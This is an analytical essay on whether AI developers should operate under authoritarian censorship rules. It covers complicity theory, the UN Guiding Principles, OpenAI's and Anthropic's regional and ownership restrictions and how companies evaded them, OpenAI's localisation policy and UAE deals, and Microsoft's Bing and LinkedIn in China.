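What a firm does after it refuses may show its motives. If it cares about users in the country, it might make its uncensored service easier to reach from there, or pay for tools that help people get around the state's blocks. If it leaves and takes no further interest, the accusation of self-regard is more plausible. Firms that stay may also be acting in their own interest, as Google said it partly was. A firm's motives don't settle whether its decision is right, since it can do the right thing for a selfish reason.

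### Silence as complicity

In *The Duty to Protect* (2010), Florian Wettstein distinguishes four forms of corporate complicity. A company is directly complicit when it contributes to a particular violation. Wettstein suggests the example of Yahoo, which gave the Chinese government confidential information about dissidents' accounts. A company is indirectly complicit when it supports a regime's general ability to commit abuses, for instance by helping to maintain its financial infrastructure. Beneficial complicity is knowingly profiting from abuses, and silent complicity is failing to object to them.

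For Wettstein, a company's assistance must be substantial to count as complicity, but it doesn't have to be indispensable. Small acts can become substantial if they continue long enough. A company can also be complicit in an abuse that would have happened without it. This is another reason the replacement claim can't refute the charge of complicity, though that claim may affect how much blame the company deserves.

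Silence is a special case because whether it makes someone complicit depends on who is silent. A frightened citizen who says nothing about an abuse isn't complicit in it, but Wettstein (2012) argues in *Silence as Complicity* that a company is if it has enough standing with the government that its protest could reasonably be expected to have an effect, because its silence then amounts to approval. He concludes that companies have a moral responsibility to help protect human rights by putting pressure on abusive host governments, though he admits that this claim is controversial.

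Wettstein's claim makes it harder to defend a censored service by saying that it will gradually widen what the state allows. That defence depends on the firm having influence, and on Wettstein's account influence brings a duty to speak. If the firm keeps quiet to protect its licence, it becomes silently complicit as well. If it denies having any influence, it can no longer promise gradual improvement.

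Withdrawing from a country doesn't necessarily end a company's duty to oppose abuses there. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Legitimate human rights advocacy* advises that companies should oppose abuses connected to their mission, operations or business relations, and should join others in speaking out against severe, systematic and continuing violations. They needn't act as watchdogs over a country's whole human rights record. A developer that has left a country may have no operations there, but if its stated mission is to give everyone access to information, that mission still connects it to the censorship.

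### Whether a censorship agreement can be rotten

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks some agreements are so bad that ordinary benefits can't justify them. In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006), he defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they weren't human. His main test case is the American Constitution, whose framers accepted slavery to form the union. In a later talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), he calls such an order an inhuman regime and warns against agreeing to maintain one "even passively".

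Most censorship agreements don't meet this definition. Refusing to answer a question about history wrongs the person who asked, but it isn't cruel and doesn't treat her as less than human. Also, not every oppressive state is an inhuman regime. In the 2009 talk, Margalit said that clerical rule in Iran was not one in his sense, though he thought it might be turning into one. He regards rotten compromises as a tiny subset of political compromises. Others may be shabby without being so bad that they must be avoided whatever the consequences, and an agreement to stop a chatbot from discussing the events of 1989 would usually be one of these.

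Margalit allows that an agreement can be clearly rotten without being a clear case of compromise, so a bad censorship licence can't be defended by arguing that it isn't a compromise. One might argue this because Margalit is concerned with agreements between groups and states, and a clear case of compromise requires concessions from both sides, whereas a licence applicant usually accepts the state's terms.

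Now suppose that a state holds a large part of a religious minority in camps where guards torture them, and that it requires chatbots to describe the camps as schools. Secrecy helps such a system survive, because people who believe the official account have no reason to object. A developer that trains its model to repeat that account is helping to maintain an order based on cruelty and humiliation. This fits Margalit's definition much better than a lie about a massacre decades ago, which may do no more than protect the people responsible. The firm could reply that one chatbot makes little difference to a state with so many other ways of controlling information. Critics and defenders would probably disagree about whether that matters, because Margalit's definition has no minimum for how large a contribution must be.

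Margalit allows an exception only if the agreement prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. More accurate answers about medicine or economics would not be enough. He also limits how long the benefits can take. On slavery, he asks whether the framers could believe in good faith that the union would help to end it, and whether it would do so within a generation, since he rejects sacrificing living people for their descendants. A firm that expected its presence to open up the country would have to expect this soon enough to help the people in the camps.

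Margalit also distinguishes among inhuman regimes. According to a review in Commonweal, he suggests that compromise with Stalin was more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, whose regime denied the humanity of some people altogether. He thinks the Munich agreement of 1938 was rotten because of who signed it, whatever its terms. Brenkert would rather rule out actions than partners. He accepts that it might sometimes be necessary to compromise with a Nazi, but never over the creation of a concentration camp.

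A developer following Brenkert's approach could examine each restriction separately, accepting one on insults to officials and rejecting one on the camps. A licence makes this hard because China's standards put all political content under the same broad headings, and a firm can't openly agree to only some of them.

### Three meanings of legitimation

When critics say that a firm legitimises censorship, they may mean that its presence improves the regime's standing abroad. Margalit argues that compromise confers legitimacy on the other side's point of view, and that accepting someone as a negotiating partner is sometimes harder than reaching an agreement. Wettstein describes a campaign group, Dream for Darfur, that accused sponsors of the 2008 Beijing Olympics of helping China to present itself "in glowing terms" while it supported the Sudanese government. Evidence for the charge against an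 AI developer would include foreign officials or companies citing its presence when they defend or copy China's rules. A Chinese press release promoting the firm's presence would show only that the government hoped for such an effect.

The charge may instead be that a firm's compliance leads citizens to see censorship as normal. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of a survey sample that a respected foreign developer follows the censorship rules, then asking everyone how acceptable the rules are. If the firm's example matters, the half told about it should be more accepting.

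The legitimating effect may depend on whether users notice the censorship. The legal scholar Tim Wu, whom Brenkert quotes, worried that China was making filtering "a basic fact of the Web", partly because a filtered search still feels free. People can't come to accept a restriction they don't know about, so silent omission would only keep them ignorant. Disclosed omission might lead users to accept the restriction, since they would repeatedly see a famous company treat it as routine. It might equally annoy them. Brenkert mentions an argument that Google's conduct drew attention to the government's insecurity, but he doesn't settle the dispute. An experiment could compare people who see notices that results were removed with people who see unexplained gaps.

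Finally, critics may mean that the rules gain force because a respected firm obeys them. Wettstein, writing about corporations, observes that some institutions acquire authority simply because nobody challenges their power. Something similar could happen to a censor's rules. The evidence would be companies citing the new entrant as their reason for dropping objections, or regulators using its compliance to pressure others. A general rise in compliance would be weaker evidence, since stricter enforcement could also cause it. The effect may be strongest for the first major foreign developer to license a general-purpose chatbot in China, because other major foreign developers could no longer say that none of them had accepted the rules.

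### What international standards ask of a firm

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for companies in this position, though they aren't legally binding. Under Principle 19, a company's response should depend on how it is involved in an abuse and how much leverage it has. If it contributes to the abuse, it should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. If its only connection is through a business partner, it should use its leverage over the partner or try to gain some.

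Under the commentary on Principle 19, a company that has no leverage and can't get any should consider ending the relationship. It should first assess whether leaving would harm people's rights. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

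The reply that withdrawal also harms users carries weight in the required assessment. Someone may rely on a censored chatbot to understand a diagnosis or to write to a landlord in a second language. Ending a service that people depend on usually harms them more than never offering it, so a firm might have good reason to stay out of one country but remain in another. The assessment also has to count the people put at risk if the service stays, including any whose questions end up with the police.

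Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law and respect human rights wherever they operate. When local law keeps them from fully doing both, they should honour the principles of human rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to show their efforts. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance.

For a developer that trains refusals into its own model, the two principles support different courses of action. Principle 19 calls for it to stop contributing, which may require leaving, while Principle 23 makes some allowance for a company under legal pressure. Neither principle creates a general duty to leave countries that censor, or settles whether a firm may enter one knowing that it will face such pressure.

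The Global Network Initiative, which internet companies founded in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, tells its member companies to respect and work to protect users' freedom of expression when governments make demands that conflict with international standards. Under its guidelines, they should ask for written demands that state a legal basis, interpret those demands narrowly, and challenge some of them. When they remove content, they should tell users why and on whose authority.

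These instructions are most useful when an official asks a company to remove a particular item. In China, a developer compiles its own keyword library, so it has no written demand to interpret narrowly or challenge. According to Brenkert, Google similarly had to work out for itself which terms to filter.

### Leaving one country and serving another

A firm that refuses to work under one authoritarian government while serving another should expect people to ask why. Harvard International Review's *Social Not Work* criticises Google for keeping a Saudi government app in its store. The app lets men monitor the location of women under their guardianship and limit when and where they travel. Google investigated after a public outcry and decided to keep it. A company that refused on principle to filter searches in China but distributed that app would have to explain what principle rules out the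 first and allows the second.

A firm may have good reasons for treating two countries differently. The abuse may be worse in one country, or the firm may contribute to it more directly. The firm may be able to mitigate the harm in only one of them, or its own government may have made the decision for it. Lepora and Goodin's factors help compare the cases. Distributing another party's app is a less direct contribution than training one's own model to censor, and the distributor can remove the app quickly. But the Saudi app restricts where women can go, which may be a worse wrong than withholding information, so the firm couldn't justify the different treatment by its role alone.

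If the firm has no good explanation for the inconsistency, it is harder to believe that the firm left on principle. The inconsistency doesn't show that leaving was a mistake, since the firm could also correct it by withdrawing from the second country.

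## Whom AI developers have shut out, and the reasons they gave

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their limits on customers in China, Russia and several other countries, and Anthropic has extended its limits to companies controlled from those countries. Their announcements are good evidence of what the companies forbid and the reasons they gave, but weaker evidence of their motives. A company can stress a reason that sounds good and leave out the deciding one, such as cost, legal advice or a wish to please its own government.

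Both companies start from a supported-region list, which names the countries and territories where people may use their services. They don't have to say why a country isn't on it.

### OpenAI's block in July 2024

On 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed users of its API to say that from 9 July it would take additional measures to block traffic from places not on its list of supported countries and regions. According to Yicai's *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, the list had 188 countries and regions but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing. OpenAI didn't name the countries it had in mind, so reporters worked them out from the list, as The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* did.

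OpenAI's products were already officially unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong before July 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. People there used ChatGPT through virtual private networks or third-party apps. Developers reached the API through proxies and servers abroad, which made their requests appear to come from elsewhere. In July 2024, OpenAI began trying harder to stop them.

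The API had mattered to people who had never written code. A developer in Shenzhen could build a Chinese-language app that sent each question through a server in Japan to OpenAI's model. The app's users needed neither a virtual private network nor an OpenAI account. But China's rules applied to any app open to the public, so a developer who wanted to stay in business had good reason to filter the answers. The API may therefore have given people in China a better assistant, but not a full account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

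OpenAI seems to have looked at where requests came from, not at who owned the company sending them. The Decoder described a developer who received a warning about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to block it. The developer ran several projects, each with its own access key, and couldn't tell which key the traffic was using. A Chinese company that sent its requests from an office in Singapore would presumably have received no warning, since Singapore was a supported location.

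OpenAI gave almost no reason for the block. A spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it didn't support access, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as enforcing an existing policy. OpenAI didn't explain why it didn't support those regions. Yicai reported that the Chinese newspaper Securities Times guessed the reasons were legal compliance and data security. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether it objected on principle to working under Chinese censorship.

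The statement also covered only OpenAI's own API. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so blocking the API did not necessarily block access through Azure.

### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic went further the next year and gave far more explanation. Its terms already barred use in certain regions because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but companies from those regions had kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates.

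If a group in Hangzhou owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore, that firm can't use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot and family of models. The same is true if the group wholly owns a Luxembourg holding company that owns 60 percent of the firm. It is unclear from the announcement whether the firm would be barred if the group owned only 60 percent of the holding company. The group would then control both companies, but its share of the Singapore firm's value would be only 36 percent. A firm just under the 50 percent ownership threshold could also be barred, because Anthropic's broader test is whether the ownership structure puts the firm under control from an excluded country, and the threshold is given as one case of such control.

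Anthropic's main argument is that a company under Chinese control may be legally required to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of what its staff want or where they work. The company could then use Claude through a subsidiary abroad to build things that end up serving the Chinese military or security services. This is a sensible argument for restricting access by ownership instead of location, because a government can pressure a subsidiary through its parent. The argument doesn't depend on any particular subsidiary having handed anything over.

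However, the rule doesn't match the danger exactly. Chinese officials could also pressure a German carmaker by threatening its large factories in China, but the rule doesn't bar the carmaker because nobody in China owns most of it. The rule does bar a small Chinese-owned design studio in Lisbon that no intelligence service knows about. Anthropic would probably reply that looking up who owns a customer is much easier than estimating what a government might force that customer to do.

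Anthropic also said that Chinese-controlled companies could use distillation to advance their own AI and to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company gets some of the strong model's ability without paying for the research behind it. Anthropic's argument is partly about security and partly commercial, because Anthropic is one of the companies that would face this competition.

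Distillation also complicates the engagement argument that staying out of a censored market is pointless because local companies will offer substitutes. If a foreign developer enters, those companies can study and copy its model more easily, which helps them build the substitutes. Entering the market could therefore make the claim about substitutes more accurate over time.

Finally, Anthropic cited its commitment to making sure that powerful AI advances "democratic interests". In the same announcement, it wrote about American and allied strategic interests as though they were much the same as democratic ones. The two often overlap, but the United States has undemocratic partners, so a company that served every friendly country and no hostile one would be guided more by American strategy than by democracy.

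In Lepora and Goodin's terms, this is an argument from complicity. Anthropic doesn't want to contribute to what a military or an intelligence service might do with Claude. Critics of censored chatbots have a different wrong in mind. Anthropic's stated reasons would still apply in full if China repealed every restriction on what chatbots may write but kept the power to make companies hand over data.

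### What the rule cost, and what the cost can show

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ban on Chinese-owned entities would affect revenues in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to the AFP report in Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that no major American AI company had formally and publicly imposed such a ban before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because American developers already faced barriers in China and Chinese groups had been choosing local models.

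If the estimate of lost revenue is right, it is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, since a company interested only in the next year's sales would have kept the customers. But the estimate comes from Anthropic, which gets more credit for its sacrifice if people believe the figure is large. Dropping the customers may also have given Anthropic some protection against copying and some goodwill in Washington, where it was lobbying for strong export controls. Anthropic could have held its principle sincerely and still benefited from acting on it, so the revenue figure can't show how much each motive mattered.

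If Cook is right that the excluded companies already had good local models, losing Claude did them little harm, but cutting them off also did little to keep capable AI from the Chinese state. This objection applies less to the case for stopping distillation, because a company that wants to copy Claude needs Claude's answers and can't get them from Alibaba's model.

### The Supported Regions Policy of November 2026

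Anthropic's current rules are in its Supported Regions Policy, the latest version of which took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require compliance with the policy, so a business customer that violates it is in breach of contract even if it has broken no law. The policy covers the chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code, the workplace assistant Cowork, the API, and Claude models that customers get through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026).

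A customer has to pass three tests. People must be physically in a supported place when they use Claude. Their organisation must not have its registration or headquarters in an unsupported one. And people or companies from unsupported places must not hold a controlling share of it, directly or indirectly. The location test is described in Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين*, which relays a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT and so is a weak source for the details, but it agrees with Anthropic's long-standing practice. Some invented cases show how the tests work together:

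| Who wants to use Claude | Allowed? | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of a German company who is visiting Moscow | No | Location |
| An employee of a Moscow-registered company who works in Berlin | No | Registration |
| An employee of a Singapore company that a Chinese group mostly owns | No | Control |
| A Russian citizen in Berlin who works for an independent German company | Yes | None |

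*Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, explains that a Russian passport alone does not bar someone from using Claude.

The press disagreed about whether Anthropic's restrictions were new. Vesti's *Anthropic закрыла доступ к Claude для бизнеса, связанного с Россией* called them a complete ban on Russian and Chinese companies. It added that businesses had previously been able to keep using Claude by relocating their teams or formally changing jurisdiction. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* described a tightening of the rules, but noted that Anthropic's documents call it a clarification of existing rules. The Geek, citing an explanation Anthropic published on 8 October, said there was no new ban.

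Anthropic's description is mostly right. The 2025 announcement had already excluded companies under the control of unsupported jurisdictions "regardless of where they operate", so a Russian firm that moved its programmers to Serbia or reincorporated in Cyprus under the same owners was breaking the rules before November 2026. Vesti was describing what firms had managed to do despite those rules. Al-Manar also cites a report by the Russian site Rozetked that the previous version of the policy, dated 12 May 2026, contained the same provisions.

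Anthropic's wording may still have become broader. In 2025, its 50 percent threshold referred to ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, while the 2026 policy, as Vedomosti describes it, also covers control by individuals from those regions. That could matter a great deal to exiles. A developer concerned with democratic interests may well want to help a Russian journalist who fled to Berlin and founded a publishing company there, but the policy could exclude her company if "from" refers to citizenship rather than residence. The Geek's example concerns an employee of someone else's company, so it doesn't settle the question for an owner.

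Anthropic filed for a public share sale in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Kommersant reported that the company linked its stricter policy to the sale because it wanted to be rid of customers who broke its regional rules. That would be a believable commercial motive, but Kommersant's report is the only source for the link.

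### Selling to Chinese companies in Singapore

Other developers have not adopted Anthropic's rule. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies that the US government accuses of links to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explained that the sales were legal because American export controls apply to named companies and places. Singapore isn't a restricted place, and the subsidiaries count on paper as Singaporean businesses.

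After the newspaper contacted it, OpenAI said it had suspended API access the month before for users affiliated with Alibaba, one of the groups, over concerns about illicit use, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. OpenAI was responding to suspected conduct, whereas Anthropic would have refused the same customers because of who owned them. OpenAI's approach is fairer to a subsidiary that has done nothing wrong, but it requires the developer to catch the misuse, possibly after the damage is done.

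These sales are a real example of the replacement claim, although they don't involve censorship. If Anthropic refuses to supply Tencent's Singapore office and OpenAI is willing, Tencent loses Anthropic's models but still has access to American AI. Anthropic's refusal would accomplish more if its American rivals joined it, which may be one reason it has asked for government restrictions instead of relying on its own policy. It could fairly say, as Glover would have allowed, that its example might change what other developers consider respectable, but that hadn't happened ten months after the ownership rule. Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier developer that restricted sales to companies controlled from China, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

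Whether such a sale involves the developer in censorship depends on what the customer builds with the model. Knowing that the customer is Chinese, or that it is registered in Singapore, doesn't settle the question.

### How companies got round the bans

Some companies got around Anthropic's restrictions. The Free Press Journal, summarising another Financial Times investigation, reported that the payments company Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. These practices broke Anthropic's terms, but reportedly not American or Chinese law. Vedomosti reported that people in the industry put the Russian market for platforms that connect businesses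 to foreign models, including Claude, at about 3 billion roubles a year.

Distillers have even less reason to identify themselves. In a letter to American senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of running a large distillation campaign in mid-June 2026, with thousands of fake accounts and tens of millions of exchanges with Claude. This is the company's claim, not an independent finding. If accurate, it shows how little an ownership rule can do by itself. The rule gives Anthropic grounds to close an account once it knows who is behind it, but users can hide that with a false identity.

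The company has therefore turned to detection, checking for signs such as the time zone of a user's computer and looking for "transfer stations" that relay requests through accounts abroad. It has also reportedly asked for government identity documents when an account looks suspicious.

Those methods don't distinguish well between a ByteDance engineer and a student in Chengdu who uses a virtual private network to read about 1989. Her computer is also set to Beijing time. She may be unwilling to send a foreign company her identity card, and she would still be breaking the location rule if she did. Anthropic justified its ownership rule by what large companies might do under state pressure, but enforcing its regional limits can also cut individuals off from an uncensored source. The reasons about corporate ownership hardly apply to these people, who are shut out because the developer has refused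 to serve the place where they live.

Sometimes a developer's home government decides who loses access. According to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to ensure compliance. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, so the episode is evidence of American policy rather than of the company's view of any foreign government.

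### The authoritarian states that developers do serve

AI developers' supported-region lists include many authoritarian countries, so authoritarian rule alone doesn't explain which countries they exclude. The table compares the countries where OpenAI supported its API in June 2026 with those listed in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* as of April.

| Country | How it is governed | OpenAI's API | Claude |
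|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Absolute monarchy | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Federation of hereditary monarchies | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | One-party communist state | Yes | Yes |
| Laos | One-party communist state | Yes | Yes |
| Turkmenistan | Presidency handed from father to son in 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Eritrea | No national election since independence in 1993 | Yes | No |
| Afghanistan | Taliban rule | Yes | No |
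| Myanmar | Army seized power in 2021 | Yes | No |
| China | One-party communist state | No | No |
| Russia | Elections without a genuine opposition | No | No |

The pattern is the same in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Besides China and Russia, neither company lists Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Venezuela. The United States has had hostile relations with these countries or has imposed sanctions on them. Both companies serve Vietnam and Laos, which have much the same form of government as China, so American foreign policy predicts the omissions better than form of government does. Hong Kong is also missing from both lists, but Taiwan is included.

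OpenAI's list of countries where its API is supported had 13 that Anthropic's list lacked. Several, including Sudan, Yemen and Myanmar, have been at war or under sanctions, and a cautious company might avoid them because of legal risk or fraud. Neither list includes reasons for individual countries, and OpenAI doesn't publish a list of excluded places.

People in a country on the list may still be unable to use the service freely. The government may block it, and the developer may adapt it to local law, as OpenAI planned to do in the Emirates. Serving these countries isn't necessarily wrong. People in Turkmenistan have very few sources of independent information, so an uncensored chatbot could be more useful to them than to almost anyone.

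Anthropic could cite security to defend treating China differently from Turkmenistan. China has a powerful military and an AI industry that could learn from Claude, and Turkmenistan has neither. That position is consistent, but it depends on what a state could do with the technology, not on how the state treats its citizens. The legal-compulsion argument is harder to confine to China, because a company in Saudi Arabia would also struggle to refuse its government. To explain why Saudi companies may use Claude, Anthropic would have to say that it worries less about what the Saudi government would do with their data, or that it considers Saudi Arabia a US partner.

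### Refusing to censor as a reason

Neither OpenAI's 2024 statement nor Anthropic's 2025 announcement cites unwillingness to censor as a reason for staying out of China. OpenAI gave no underlying reason. Anthropic came closest when it cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks", since China's rules on what chatbots may say are a regulatory risk. But a company can call a rule risky because it is expensive to follow, or because breaking it might endanger employees, without thinking the rule unjust.

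The ownership rule would also be a strange way to avoid censoring. It excludes Chinese-owned companies in Singapore and Lisbon, where Chinese law doesn't require a developer to alter its answers, and it would still exclude them if Beijing ended censorship.

It is also unclear whether either company had an offer to refuse, since neither company's statement mentions Beijing offering to license a censored version. A developer that has never had such an offer hasn't shown whether it would accept one. Based on these statements, critics can't cite OpenAI or Anthropic as an AI company that turned down the Chinese market to avoid censorship.

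A refusal is unlikely to change what other developers think of censorship unless they know the reason for it. A developer that leaves quietly gives its competitors no principle to adopt. If a developer says it is leaving because China is an adversary, the principle applies only to adversaries, so a competitor could agree with all of Anthropic's announcement and still build a censored chatbot for Saudi Arabia.

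## Services offered under local speech rules, and options in between

A developer that agrees to follow a country's speech rules can announce its omissions or hide them, and it can write the filter itself or leave that to a partner. Three questions help to compare these arrangements. The first is whether users know that something is missing, since those who know can look elsewhere. The second is who chooses what to omit. A developer that chooses for itself can read a vague law narrowly, but it also becomes more directly complicit. The third is whether the developer can afford to leave the market, because one that can't will find it hard to refuse when officials ask it to censor more.

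### OpenAI's localisation policy

*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out OpenAI's approach to localisation, which means adapting a model to a country's language, law and norms. The approach is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments versions of OpenAI's models fitted to local needs. The document describes a fairly harmless pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

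Under the policy, localisation may change a model's language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI promises to identify anything it adds in the same way. This goes further than Google's promise in 2006 to tell users when it had removed search results.

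These promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A shorter list of red lines applies to every deployment, including versions built for governments. It rules out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". A government chatbot would cross the last of these lines if it falsely told voters that an opposition party had pulled out of an election, but it might not cross any of them by declining to discuss a massacre.

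The promise about facts also has an exception in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave: "localization (except as it relates to legal compliance) should never override any principles" ranking above a guideline, the lowest level of instruction. OpenAI's February policy repeats the rule without the words in brackets. But OpenAI also promises there to flag content omitted "due to legal requirements", so it evidently still expects to make such omissions.

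The exception is broad enough to cover honesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, one step above guidelines, so the rule protects them from localisation except where the law requires otherwise. The post also mentions OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation, often out of the user's sight. A developer can also slant answers through further training or a separate filter.

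OpenAI encourages companies that build on its API and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their staff to follow the consumer principles, but doesn't require them to. It justifies this by saying that people can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. That is a fair answer in the Emirates, but it wouldn't help someone in a country that blocks ChatGPT.

### When the law forbids a fact

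Suppose a law forbids any mention of the deaths in Beijing in 1989, and a user asks ChatGPT what happened there. OpenAI could have the model refuse and explain that the law prevents an answer. A refusal would present no facts, so it couldn't present them in an unbalanced way. Or the model could describe the protests and the army's arrival, then tell the user that it has left out information about casualties. Every sentence would be true, but the account would be badly unbalanced, and the notice would only partly repair that. If the model wrote that the army restored order without loss of life, it would change the substance, which the policy forbids.

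So OpenAI can't keep the commitment as written while complying with such a law. It could still promise to censor no more than the law requires and to tell users about the censorship. That promise would be useful because officials can informally ask a company for things that no law demands, and OpenAI could cite its policy when it refused.

Even that promise would be hard to keep. A notice that names "information about casualties" reveals that there were casualties, so a censor might object to it. A notice that mentions only "public order" would satisfy the censor but give the user very little information. A law could also forbid the notice, and OpenAI's policy leaves open whether the company would then drop the notice, refuse the whole question or leave the country.

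A conversation can also be unbalanced even if each answer is fair. Suppose a user asks ten questions about a ruler's record, and the honest answers to five are unflattering. If the law forbids those five answers, the user gets five accurate, favourable answers and five notices that an answer was withheld. A careful user will allow for the gaps, but someone who asks only two or three questions may never see a notice.

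A law as vague as China's would largely leave OpenAI to decide what to remove. One of the company's goals in the Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, so it has a reason to remove too much rather than too little. OpenAI could show how it resolves such conflicts by publishing the topics it restricts in each country and the law it relies on.

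### The version for the Emirati government

Albergotti's report on the Emirates, published the same day as OpenAI's policy, describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was building with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, so the state could influence any decision left to the company.

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. Some of his unnamed sources said the model would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The details were still under discussion, and content restrictions were only a possibility.

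The public would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted to Emirati law. OpenAI's consumer promises cover residents who ask it about the ruling family, but presumably not civil servants who ask the government's tuned version, since that product is made for an organisation. The harm may be small if only civil servants use the tuned version, because they can guess whose views it reflects and can open the ordinary ChatGPT on their phones. It would be more serious if the government put the tuned version in schools or on public websites, where people might mistake the monarchy's position for a neutral answer.

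It isn't clear whether OpenAI has finished this version. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes several agreements that Abu Dhabi signed with the company in November 2026, but doesn't mention such a chatbot. Under one, OpenAI's models will help officials check permit applications against regulations. The only part in operation is a pilot on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Another is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 company, to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education. Neither has any obvious connection with political speech.

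OpenAI's other business ties to the UAE affect whether it could stop offering a chatbot tuned to local speech rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with G42 among the partners. According to Albergotti, MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, had bought shares in OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi might be crucial again as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise another $50 billion. OpenAI could switch off such a chatbot in an afternoon, but both sides know that a dispute over censorship might also lose it unrelated computing power and capital.

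### Bing and LinkedIn in China

Microsoft has run censored information services in China longer than any other large American company. It launched a Chinese version of its search engine, Bing, in 2009 and was still running it in 2025. Microsoft filters the content itself. Users may see a notice that something is missing, but it doesn't specify what, so outside researchers have had to test Bing to find out.

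Bing filters its results in China, but the authorities have still made it suspend its automatic search suggestions there twice, for 30 days starting in December 2021 and for a week in March 2022. Microsoft also sells software and cloud services in China and employs engineers there. It could close Bing and keep those operations, but officials who resented the closure could use them to punish the company.

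LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft bought in 2016, opened its Chinese service in 2014. Jeff Weiner, then its chief executive, made the engagement argument, writing that LinkedIn disagreed with government censorship but that staying out of China would deny professionals there a way to connect with others abroad. He promised to restrict content only as far as the law required and to be open about doing so.

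In 2021, LinkedIn hid the profiles of several foreign journalists and academics from users in China. It told the profile owners and offered to review the decision if they edited the offending section, which invited them to censor themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, promises in its policy to tell the reader.

That October, LinkedIn announced that it would close the censored service, citing a "significantly more challenging operating environment" and greater compliance requirements. It replaced the service with InCareer, a job-listings app that left almost no room for politics because it had no news feed and no way to share posts. InCareer closed in August 2023, and this time LinkedIn blamed competition and the economy. It kept only a business that helps companies in China to recruit, advertise and train staff abroad.

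### Apple and Alibaba

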